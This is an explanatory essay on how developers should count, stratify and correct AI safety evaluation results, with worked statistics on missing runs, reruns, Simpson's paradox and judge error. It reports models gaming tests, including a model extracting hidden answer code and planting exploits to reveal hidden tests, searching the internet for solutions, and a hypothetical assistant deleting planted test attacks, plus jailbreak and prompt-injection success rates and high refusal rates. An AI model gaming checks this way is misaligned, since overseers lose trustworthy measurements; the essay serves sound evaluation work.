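Refusals can reverse a ranking when models differ in how often they decline to answer. In the 2025 exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI found that Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, which check whether a model makes up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Invented figures for 100 questions show how much the denominator matters:

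| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that often refuses | 70 | 18 | 12 | 12% | 40% |
| Model that seldom refuses | 10 | 63 | 27 | 27% | 30% |

The first model gives users fewer wrong answers overall, but when it does answer, it is more likely to be wrong. If a developer publishes the counts of refusals, right answers and wrong answers, readers can calculate both rates.

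A judge sometimes fails to produce a verdict on a reply. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested Fo, a personal assistant made by their own company, against five other set-ups. Two AI models from different families graded each run on the email tasks. If the two disagreed on a criterion, the researchers counted the run as unmeasured unless another check had already recorded a violation. Of each set-up's 882 runs, between 8 and 26 were unmeasured, mostly because of such disagreements.

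The researchers sensibly did not rerun those cases. Graders are most likely to disagree about borderline behaviour, and a rerun would tend to replace a borderline case with a clear one. Asking a person to settle the disagreement would keep the original behaviour in the results.

A test can also end before the hazard appears. In some of these tasks, the trap appears only after the assistant writes to somebody, and occasionally the assistant never wrote. Olieslagers and colleagues left those runs out of the trust score but still marked the errand as unfinished if the task measured completion. Counting such a run as a trap avoided would have rewarded the assistant for doing nothing.

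### Rule-breaking by the model

An attempt in which the model cheats still has an outcome, but people can reasonably disagree about how to score it. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, the choice of scoring changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

METR was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

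| What METR does with the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do. It published under terms that let OpenAI review the text.

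The first number describes tasks the model completes within the rules, and the last describes tasks it passes by any means. Discarding the runs was not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three treatments can correct for cheating that METR failed to detect. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

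Counting cheating as failure is cautious when a company is advertising its model's abilities, but it gives the most reassuring number when the company is arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the 11.3-hour figure.

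Cheating can make a model look safe as well as capable. For example, an email assistant might find the file that lists the attack emails planted for the test and delete them all unread. Every attack would fail, but the test would give no evidence of how the assistant would handle a real attack, which wouldn't be on any list. The developer should give runs like these their own row in the disposition table and calculate the attack success rate with and without them.

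### Reruns

Rerunning a missing attempt fills in its outcome, but it also gives the developer a second chance at a favorable one. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time, and staff rerun half of the successes because something about them looked odd. If they keep the second result each time, the published rate falls to about 5.5%.

Zeng and colleagues have rules that prevent this. They rerun an attempt only for a documented infrastructure fault, never for a low score, and keep the task, model and settings the same. Each planned slot gets exactly one valid score, and they don't pick the best of several valid runs. In the current version of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues also fix the replacement run in advance and accept whatever result it gives.

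Reruns can bring coverage up to 100% without removing bias. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs at one attack goal, 80 are short, and the attack succeeds in four of them. The other 20 are long, and the attack would succeed in ten of them if they all finished, so the true rate is 14%. If half of the long runs crash, including five that would have succeeded, the developer scores 90 runs and finds nine successes, or 10%. Rerunning each crashed attempt until it finishes doesn't correct this, because long runs keep crashing and short ones replace them. The developer ends up with 100 scored runs and a rate that is still about 10%.

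A report needs to give the number of discarded runs as well as the final coverage. In an earlier version of Accelerate Bench, eight agents each had three runs at each of 32 tasks. Liu and colleagues filled all 768 slots, but their accounting table also lists 427 runs that they did not score. Of these, 215 ended because the model's API kept failing and 108 because the infrastructure cancelled the job. Another 65 were eligible but went unused because only the three most recent runs counted.

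Liu and colleagues discarded 65 eligible runs, which would be worrying if they had chosen them by score. They state that they selected runs only by finish time and status, and scheduled replacements based on coverage and API availability. They also disclose that some interrupted runs continued with a fresh eight-hour limit. In an earlier snapshot, ten of 91 such runs took more than eight hours in total, longer than the test was supposed to allow.

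### When missing outcomes bias a rate

How far a rate can be wrong depends on how many outcomes are missing and how different they would have been. Let c be the coverage, p_s the rate among scored attempts and p_m the rate that the missing attempts would have had. The rate over all planned attempts is then

p = c × p_s + (1 − c) × p_m

and the error in the published rate is

p_s − p = (1 − c) × (p_s − p_m)

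The error is zero if no attempts are missing, or if the missing attempts would have had the same overall results as the scored ones. The developer knows c and p_s but has to justify any assumption about p_m.

Statisticians, following Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, classify missing data by what caused the loss. Outcomes are "missing completely at random" if the loss has no connection with the attempt, as when a power cut stops whatever happens to be running. Such losses make the developer's estimated rate less precise but don't bias it.

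The next category has the confusing name "missing at random". Whether a result is missing depends on something the developer recorded, such as the type of attack, but among attacks of the same type it doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose a developer plans 500 short attacks and 500 long ones. It scores all the short attacks and finds 10 successes. Half of the long attacks crash, and the other 250 include 30 successes. The raw rate is 40 out of 750, or 5.3%. If the missing long attacks would have succeeded at the same rate as the scored ones, all 500 would have included about 60 successes, and the rate for the full plan would be about 70 out of 1,000, or 7.0%. The developer can make this correction because it knows the type of each missing attack.

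Outcomes are "missing not at random" when whether they are missing depends on the outcomes themselves, even after accounting for all recorded data. For example, when staff stop a run because the agent seems about to do something dangerous, they remove a run that would have raised the measured rate of dangerous behavior. A developer can't tell from the scored attempts how large this effect is, but can reduce it by grading what the agent did before the stop and recording why staff intervened.

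No test of the scored data can prove that missing runs were harmless, but uneven coverage is a warning sign. In their control experiment, Lin and colleagues scored 1,786 of 1,980 planned runs, or 90%. That overall figure alone would have hidden the fact that the Qwen model accounted for 184 of the 194 missing runs. Qwen's coverage was only 54%, while most of the other configurations had no missing runs. Lin and colleagues published the counts for each configuration and withheld Qwen's accuracy because too few complete comparisons remained.

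### Worst-case bounds

A developer that doesn't know how the missing attempts would have gone can still calculate the lowest and highest possible attack success rates. For the lowest, it assumes that every missing attempt failed, and for the highest, that every one succeeded. With n planned attempts, s observed successes and m missing outcomes, the bounds are s/n and (s + m)/n.

Consider two hypothetical models that each face 1,000 planned attacks:

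| | Scored | Successful attacks | Rate among scored | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Model B | 980 | 59 | 6.0% | 5.9% | 7.9% |

The test has not established which model is safer. Model A looks slightly safer on the scored attempts, but 100 of its outcomes are missing, and its range of possible results includes all of Model B's.

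The bounds are extreme, since all 100 missing attacks are unlikely to have gone the same way. It helps to calculate how many would have to have succeeded to change the conclusion. If Model B's missing attacks resembled its scored ones, its rate over all 1,000 would be 6.0%. Model A would match that if about 15 of its 100 missing attacks had succeeded, which is three times its rate among scored attempts. A time limit that cut off the most persistent attacks could easily produce such a difference, though a power cut wouldn't.

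The disposition table can narrow the range. Suppose an outage stopped 80 of Model A's missing attempts before the attack reached the model. The developer reruns them and finds four successes. Model A now has 49 successes in 980 scored attempts, with bounds of 4.9% and 6.9%. The two ranges still overlap, but about 11 of the 20 attacks still missing would need to have succeeded for Model A to match 6.0%.

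The email filter does better on this check. Its bounds are 13.0% and 27.0%, compared with 29.0% and 32.0% without it, so the filter stopped more attacks on these 200 goals whatever the results of the missing attempts would have been. A confidence interval is still needed to account for chance in the sampling of those 200 goals, which the bounds do not cover.

Olieslagers and colleagues published counts that allow the same check on a real product, the assistant Fo. They planned 180 runs each for Fo with and without its guardrails, on tasks with traps such as an invitation to share a private detail. Fo had 10 violations in 172 measured runs with the guardrails and 20 in 173 without them. Counting the missing runs as all safe, then as all violations, gives bounds of 5.6% to 10.0% with the guardrails and 11.1% to 15.0% without them. These ranges don't overlap, so missing runs can't explain why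 Fo did better with the guardrails. Chance still might, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

Many benchmarks count every missing outcome as a failure. This is cautious when the claim is about capability, because an agent that crashed gets no credit and its published score can only be too low. In an attack test, however, a failure means that the attack did not succeed. Counting missing attempts as failed attacks puts Model A's attack success rate at 4.5%, its lowest possible value. A developer whose test software crashed on half of all attacks could halve its reported attack success rate this way. The rule also makes a model look safer in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring.

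A cautious developer counts missing outcomes against its own claim. When claiming safety, it publishes the rate of unsafe behaviour among scored attempts alongside the upper bound, which counts every missing outcome as unsafe. At the very least, it should not treat missing outcomes as good behaviour. Lin and colleagues state that they do not interpret unscored runs as refusals or as successful decisions not to act.

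### Run accounting in 2026 papers

Recent papers on AI agents differ widely in how they account for runs, even though most of them face the same kinds of failure.

| | Runs with a technical fault | Runs that exhaust their budget | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | Filtered out of the analysis of failures | Graded on what the agent left behind | Roughly 27% of trials filtered out |
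| Liu and colleagues | Replaced | Scored | 768 scored and 427 unscored runs, by reason |
| Zeng and colleagues | Rerun, with one valid score per slot | Scored under the normal rules | 600 planned runs per agent in each mode |
| Lin and colleagues | Limited retries, then unscored | Scored as failures if the agent was at fault | Coverage of 100% in the main test and 90% in a control |

The filtered Terminal-Bench trials include authentication errors, sandbox crashes and other faults that occurred before the agent had produced a result. Most of these probably had little to do with the agent's ability, and Buchanan and colleagues are right not to call them wrong answers. But 27% of trials is a lot to leave out. If an agent lost 27% of its trials and passed 60% of the rest, its pass rate over all trials could be as low as 43.8% if every missing trial were a failure, or as high as 70.8% if every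 one were a pass. A table of filtered trials by agent and reason would also show whether some agents lost many more than others, which an overall percentage can't.

These papers define "coverage" differently. Lin and colleagues use it for scored runs divided by planned runs. Buchanan and colleagues use it for the chance that at least one of several trials succeeds, so a high value in their paper does not indicate how complete the data are.

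When a rule is open to dispute, the developer can calculate the result under the alternatives. Olieslagers and colleagues used an AI model to play the assistant's user, and an audit of all 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of the user model's decisions were wrong. They excluded a run only if the mistake could have affected the score. Excluding no runs for such mistakes changed no system's rate by more than 0.8 percentage points, and excluding every run with one changed no rate by more than 2 points. The ranking stayed the same both times, so readers can accept the main result without deciding which rule is best. METR's three treatments of cheating gave very different answers, and a developer with results like that should publish all of them, as METR did.

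## Reporting different kinds of tests separately

A developer can account for every planned attempt and still publish a misleading rate, because an average over different kinds of tests depends on how many of each kind it includes. In the invented results below, two systems are each given 1,000 tests. Some are direct requests for harmful help, and in the others the tester works towards the request over several messages.

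| | Failures on direct requests | Failures on multi-turn tests | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| System D | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 80 of 500 (16.0%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |

System D fails less often on both kinds of test, yet its pooled failure rate is almost three times System C's. Half of D's tests were multi-turn, compared with a tenth of C's, and both systems fail much more often on multi-turn tests. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A developer could produce the reversal on purpose by adding easy requests to a test, but it can also happen when two teams build their test sets separately.

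The pooled rates are no reason to prefer C, but the counts do not prove that D is safer. C had only 100 multi-turn tests, so chance could easily explain the gap between 20% and 16%, and the gap on direct requests is even smaller.

The remedy is to sort the tests into strata, or groups of similar tests, and report a rate for each one.

### Differences that call for separate results

The number of turns in an attack can change which model looks safer. Cisco tested 15 commercial models and found a gap of more than 15 percentage points between single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates in eight of them. Some of the eight were more vulnerable to single-turn attacks, and others to multi-turn ones. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, 18.1% of single-turn attacks and 73.3% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against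 Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rates were 64.9% and 30.9%.

Cisco used 30,090 single-turn prompts and 1,456 multi-turn conversations. If it had pooled them in that ratio, single-turn prompts would have made up 95% of the tests. Gemini 3 Pro's overall rate would then have been about 21%, and a reader would hardly have noticed the multi-turn result.

Attack type matters for the same reason. Cisco also sorted its multi-turn attacks by strategy, such as role play or breaking a request into harmless-looking pieces. Within each strategy, the most and least resistant models were at least 79 percentage points apart, so Cisco recommends publishing a rate for every strategy.

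The tester's skill can matter even more. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, the nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) describes running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. Random search found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while expert-guided search found 385 and 231. If each attack counts at most once, 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Pooling them gives 30%, which is far from the rate for either kind of attack.

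Unskilled testers can lower the success rate in public competitions too. For a recent public red-teaming challenge, Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 broke a model at least once. The overall success rate was 2.8% per message, which includes messages from the other three quarters of participants, who never succeeded. A developer worried about expert attackers would want the rate for people who had succeeded at least once in an earlier challenge. Choosing them by their success in the same challenge would bias the rate upwards.

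A model may refuse a request in English but comply with it in another language if most of its safety training was in English. Kaur cites published attacks that do little more than translate a request, encode it or put it in the past tense. An English-only test does not measure how the model responds to translated requests.

Categories of harm need separate results because they have different consequences and are handled by different experts and safeguards. A developer might accept a 2% rate for rude replies but not for help with a biological weapon. Different kinds of misbehaviour also need separate results. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute sorted cheating on its cybersecurity tests by type. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of searching the internet for solutions, while Claude Mythos Preview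 had a particularly high rate of other violations. These problems need different fixes, since blocking internet access would do little to prevent the other violations.

Tools give a model new ways to fail, such as deleting a customer's files, which a chatbot that can only write text cannot do. How often an agent fails can also depend on the difficulty of the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, possibly because they could not solve them honestly.

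A test result applies to one version of a model in one configuration. When Cisco turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Results can also differ between models in the same family. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a single figure for "Gemini 4" would do little to help someone choose between them.

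Safeguards around a model also change the result. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, the attack success rate was 3.70% without extra safeguards, and no attack succeeded with them. The result with safeguards is relevant to customers who use the protected product. A company that runs an openly available model on its own servers may have no such protection, so it needs the result for the model alone.

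Finally, ordinary use and deliberate attack need separate tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the two kinds of test require different methods and expertise. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested only ordinary use in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They gave three agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, and no agent completed all of them both correctly and safely.

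Baek and colleagues scored safety separately from correctness. They also tracked how often a safety criterion did not apply, because an agent that reached only a few risky steps could otherwise earn a high safety score from those steps alone.

### Choosing strata in advance

A developer cannot report every difference between tests separately, so the test plan needs a rule for choosing. A sensible rule is to give a kind of test its own stratum if the tester can identify it before the attempt starts and a plausible difference in its failure rate would change the decision that the report supports.

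The first condition prevents an attempt's result from affecting which stratum it belongs to. Suppose a tester plans attacks of up to five messages and stops each one as soon as it works. If the analyst later groups the conversations by length, every conversation shorter than five messages is a success, and the five-message group contains all the failures. The groups' success rates then reflect the stopping rule rather than the danger of short and long attacks. The analyst should group attacks by their planned length instead.

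The second condition keeps the number of strata manageable. The developer of the email filter from the earlier sections might suspect that the filter misses attacks in languages other than English. If a high rate of missed attacks in those languages would delay the launch abroad, the developer should stratify the results by language, but doesn't need to stratify them by the colour of the buttons in the email program.

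Each stratum also needs enough tests to be informative. If the developer split 200 attack goals evenly across 20 languages, it would have only ten per language. It would be better to plan 100 goals in English and 100 in other languages, and to say in advance how it will combine languages that end up with too few usable tests. The report should give the number of planned and scored attempts for each stratum, since missing outcomes may be concentrated in one of them.

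A stratum's share of the test can differ from its share of real use. If 5% of attacks are multi-turn, a proportional test of 1,000 attacks would include 50. The developer can run 500 multi-turn attacks instead, learn much more about them, and correct for the difference when it calculates an overall rate.

### Standardised rates

A standardised rate makes that correction. If stratum k has f_k failures in n_k scored tests, its rate is r_k = f_k / n_k. The standardised rate over K strata is

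R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

where the weights w₁ to w_K are not negative, add up to 1 and are the same for every system in the comparison. Epidemiologists use this method to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations.

A pooled rate follows the same formula, but its weights come from each system's own mix of tests. That is how C and D ended up with different weights:

| Share of direct requests / multi-turn tests | System C | System D |
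|---|---|---|
| Each system's own mix | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| 50 / 50 for both | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| 95 / 5 for both | 1.95% | 1.56% |

The weights given to the strata greatly affect the overall rates, but D has the lower overall rate whenever both systems are weighted the same way, because its rate is lower in both strata.

When each system does better on a different kind of attack, the ranking depends on how the kinds are weighted. Gemini 3 Pro has a lower standardised rate than Nova Micro as long as multi-turn attacks make up less than about 52% of the mix. With equal weights, Gemini's rate is slightly lower, at 45.7% compared with 47.9% for Nova Micro. If 60% of the attacks are multi-turn, Nova Micro's rate is lower, at 44.5% compared with 51.2% for Gemini. Neither model is safer in general, but a report that gives only one of these comparisons would lead readers to think that one is.

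The person who will act on the rate should therefore choose the weights, or at least agree to them, before seeing the results. A buyer can use the mix of requests it expects from its customers. A regulator comparing several companies should set one mix for all of them. When a developer has to choose the weights for a system card, it should take them from records of real use, explain where they came from, and show whether another reasonable mix would change the conclusion. If nobody knows the real mix, equal weights are easy to understand, but using them still assumes that every kind of request is equally common.

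These weights reflect how often each kind of test occurs, not how harmful a failure is. Weighting by harm, such as giving chemical weapons ten times the weight of rude replies, would produce a number that is no longer a share of anything. Reporting serious harms separately is clearer.

A pooled rate is appropriate when a developer samples conversations at random from each system's real users, because it then estimates how often those users encounter a failure. But a difference between two systems' rates may arise only because their users ask for different things.

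### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports its 17 benchmarks separately. Two of them, one on reward hacking (cheating at a task) and one on prompt injection, produce quite different rankings.

Gray Swan's own page gives the reward-hacking rate as an average over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch's reporting, has results from both benchmarks, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds one for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro:

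| | Reward hacking | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of a break within 15 attacks |
| Lowest rates | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% |
| Claude models | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both 4.1% | Close behind the two Gemini models |
| Highest rates | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%; Grok 4.7, 50.9% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% |

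OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results on reward hacking, but Google models had the two best on prompt injection. The rankings overlap more at the bottom, where open models from Nvidia and Moonshot were among the worst on both. A company whose agent reads email from strangers should care most about the prompt injection results, while one that lets an agent write code unsupervised in a closed system may care more about reward hacking.

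The 15 attacks are a limit on attempts, not the number of scenarios. The Space Lab reports that the Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark Anthropic used to test Opus 5 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 distinct attacks. Gray Swan's changelog now refers to a version 2.0, so the current numbers may differ.

The reward-hacking figure is itself a standardised rate, with each of the 25 scenarios given 4% of the weight. A model scores 4.0% if it always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. In the first case the model has a single flaw that a developer might be able to fix, while in the second it is slightly unreliable everywhere. A buyer needs the results for each scenario to tell which description fits Opus 5.5's 4.1% better.

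One overall score for the tracker would combine a share of runs with a chance of being broken within 15 attacks, so it would have no clear meaning. It would also average over different tests for different models, since GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and GPT-6.2 Sol has nine. For Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan's front page highlights chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking, which average 6.6%. For Gemini 4 Hydrogen, it highlights reward hacking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative design), which average 22.1%. Hydrogen's average is more than three times as high, but reward hacking is the only category included in both averages.

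Some companies publish a single security score. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Hofer, Fischer and Baader, uses a scale from 0 to 1,000, where lower is safer. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra gets 83 and GPT 5.5 gets 92. A buyer who sees only the leaderboard cannot tell whether Terra is a little better against every attack, or much better against one and worse against another.

Readers also have to consider who ran the tests. Gray Swan (2026) states in its launch release that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. But it also does private evaluations for AI developers, and it built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models. There is no sign that this helped Nvidia on prompt injection, where its Nemotron model did worst.

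The release also gives 0.7% as the lowest reward-hacking rate, while the tracker's page gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two figures may belong to different versions, since the release lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol among the best models but not GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is too small to matter here, but it is a good reason to include a date and exact model version with every rate.

### Test prompts and real use

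Common weights cannot fix a mismatch between the tests inside a stratum and what people ask in practice. If a test of 1,000 requests includes only two questions about drug doses written in slang, a model could fail both and still have a failure rate of 0.2%. If 30% of real requests are of this kind and the model fails them all, its failure rate in use will be at least 30%. The developer could correct for this if it had recorded slang as a stratum, although two tests are too few for a reliable rate. If the test had included no such questions, the developer would have no rate to reweight.

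Kaur argues more generally that a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the test resembles use. The harmful cases could all involve kinds of input that users send constantly but the test barely covers.

Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with ordinary chatbot queries, described earlier, found a wide gap in wording. Kaur repeated the comparison with a language model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, and found a similar gap. The test prompts had a similarity score of 0.19 with each other and 0.055 with the real queries. On other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both benchmarks does not bring a developer much closer to covering ordinary use.

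The benchmarks may still be good tests of attacks, since their designers wanted prompts that ordinary users wouldn't write. The comparison did not measure how closely those prompts match real attack traffic. No public collection of real attacks exists, and Kaur considers building one more urgent than expanding the existing benchmarks.

Red-teaming competitions are a partial substitute. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Competitors adapt and persist, so their attacks are more realistic than a fixed list. But the organisers write the scenarios, and criminals may choose different targets and tricks.

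The choice of scenarios can greatly affect test results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reports that all eight leading models tested as company agents failed most of 147 prompt-injection scenarios. The best models on Gray Swan's benchmark failed less than 3% of the time, even with 15 attacks. Cohen and Segal work for a security vendor, which gives them a reason to look for hard cases, but a buyer cannot dismiss their result for that reason. The tests differ in their scenarios and possibly in what they count as failure, so neither rate can represent the overall risk of prompt injection.

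A report can address this by stating which part of real use each stratum represents. Kaur treats deployment as a mixture of ordinary use, requests that resemble misuse, and deliberate attacks, including translated, encoded and role-play versions. A developer that has tested only some of these parts should report rates for those and state that it has none for the rest.

### The costs of splitting results

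The most obvious drawback of reporting results separately is that the groups become small. Eight features with two values each make 256 combinations, so a test of 1,000 attacks would have about four per combination. Most of those rates would be 0%, 25% or 50%, mainly by luck. It is usually better to give a rate for each feature separately and combine only features that are likely to interact, such as the type of attack and the safeguard meant to stop it.

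Even large tests can be too small to split. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. To claim that improvement in each of five strata, the developer needs that many prompts in every stratum.

More strata also mean more comparisons, so more differences will look convincing by chance. Cisco recommends a safety review for any new model whose attack success rate rises by more than three percentage points on the attacks that succeed most often. That is a reasonable precaution, but small tests would often trigger it by chance. With 100 attacks on each version and a true success rate of 20% for both, a rise that large would appear more than a quarter of the time.

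Developers can also pick strata after seeing the results. If a model does badly overall, they can usually find a language or topic in which it did well and focus the announcement on it. A critic can likewise search 50 groups for the worst one and present it as typical. Results from a split that was not in the plan are exploratory, and the developer should label and confirm them like any other exploratory result.

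Choosing the tests themselves after seeing failures causes a similar problem. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates it reports from deliberate searches, because its researchers often tailored the scenarios to the models they were working on. Another model may have a lower rate only because nobody looked for the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

Developers should still report an alarming result in a small or unplanned group. If three of five attacks in Welsh succeed, the developer should report that count and run more tests in Welsh.

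### Partial pooling and worst-stratum rates

Partial pooling gives steadier estimates for small strata by moving each stratum's rate towards the average, and moving it further when the stratum has fewer tests. It is a compromise between estimating each language's rate separately, which gives erratic rates for languages with few tests, and combining all languages, which hides the differences between them.

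Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, which treats the true rates of the strata as varying around a common average. In a simple version, the estimate for a stratum with f failures in n tests is

(f + mμ) / (n + m)

where μ is the average rate across strata and m sets the strength of the pull. It is as if every stratum started with m extra tests that failed at the average rate. The model estimates both from the data. If the strata differ by little more than chance would produce, m is large and the estimates move close together. If they differ widely, m is small and each stratum mostly keeps its own rate.

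Suppose a developer tests 20 languages, and the model arrives at an average of 10% and an m of 40:

| Language | Failures | Separate rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 10 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Second | 4 of 10 | 40% | 16.0% |
| Third | 160 of 400 | 40% | 37.3% |

The pooled estimates are more sensible predictions because ten tests without a failure are weak evidence that a language is perfectly safe, and four failures in ten tests are weaker evidence of a serious problem than 160 in 400.

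However, the second language may really have a 40% failure rate, and a developer that published only the pooled 16% would be playing down a possible safety problem. Partial pooling also assumes that nobody had a reason beforehand to expect one stratum to be worse than the others, so it would be wrong to pull the rate for expert attacks towards the rate for beginners. The developer should publish the original counts next to the pooled estimates and use the gap between them to decide where to test more.

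Worst-stratum reporting is more cautious because it gives the highest rate in any stratum alongside the average. In the opening example, the highest rates are 20% for C and 16% for D. This method suits deliberate attacks because attackers do not keep to a fixed mix of attack types. Someone who finds that multi-turn attacks work will use them every time, so the low rate on direct requests will be no protection.

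The highest of many small-sample rates is usually higher than the true rate, though. If 20 strata have 25 tests each and a true failure rate of 10%, the worst will typically show five or six failures, or 20% to 24%. A developer can avoid this by retesting the worst stratum with new attacks and reporting that result as well. It shouldn't merge the worst stratum with a safer one after seeing the rates, because that would hide the problem.

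### What system cards separate

VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results separately for four kinds of agent, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores by test, not by kind of agent. Anthropic's recent system cards also give results with and without safeguards. A buyer can use these results to compare Anthropic's models for the kind of agent it plans to deploy, but not to compare them with models that other developers tested differently. VentureBeat's comparison of four developers shows that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's benchmark and its own browser test, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

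OpenAI's newer cards, such as the one for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, separate their results more. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Separating flags by severity is useful because a large drop in trivial flags could otherwise hide a rise in serious ones. If both models had the same tasks, a different mix of tasks cannot explain the improvement. But Astra could still have done worse on some kinds of task, and readers would need the flags by task type to check.

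The most useful addition a developer can make is a table of counts, with the number of failures and scored tests for every stratum and system. Readers can then apply their own weights, combine small groups or calculate margins of error. With rates alone, they can only apply weights. Separate tables for language and attack type don't show the results for multi-turn attacks in French, so the developer should also publish a file with the counts for each combination of language and attack type, even if most of the counts are too small to discuss in the report.

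Stanford AIMS Lab shows how each combination of model and defence did on individual items in AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. Developers often can't share that much detail for dangerous topics or for tests they want to reuse. Gray Swan, for instance, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But the number of failures in a stratum doesn't reveal the prompts or answers, so a developer can usually publish it even when the tests have to remain secret.

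## Scoring errors, small samples and results with no failures

A developer can account for every attempt, split the results sensibly and still publish a wrong rate because the judge made mistakes or the test was too small. A bigger test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so it is worth checking the judge before adding more prompts.

### How judge errors change a rate

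A judge can flag a harmless response or miss a harmful one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If α is the share of responses that really are harmful, the judge correctly flags TPR × α of all responses and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α). On average, the developer will see the sum of the two:

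expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems respond harmfully half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. These error rates produce their result:

| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
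| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of E's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of F's harmless ones. Both kinds of mistake lower accuracy equally, so accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. It is even less useful when failures are rare. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

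A developer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for E and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for F, which both equal 50%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The developer has to measure the judge's error rates on the same system whose rate is being corrected. If the developer measured them only on E and used them for F, the corrected rate for F would be 73%, further from the truth than the original 60%.

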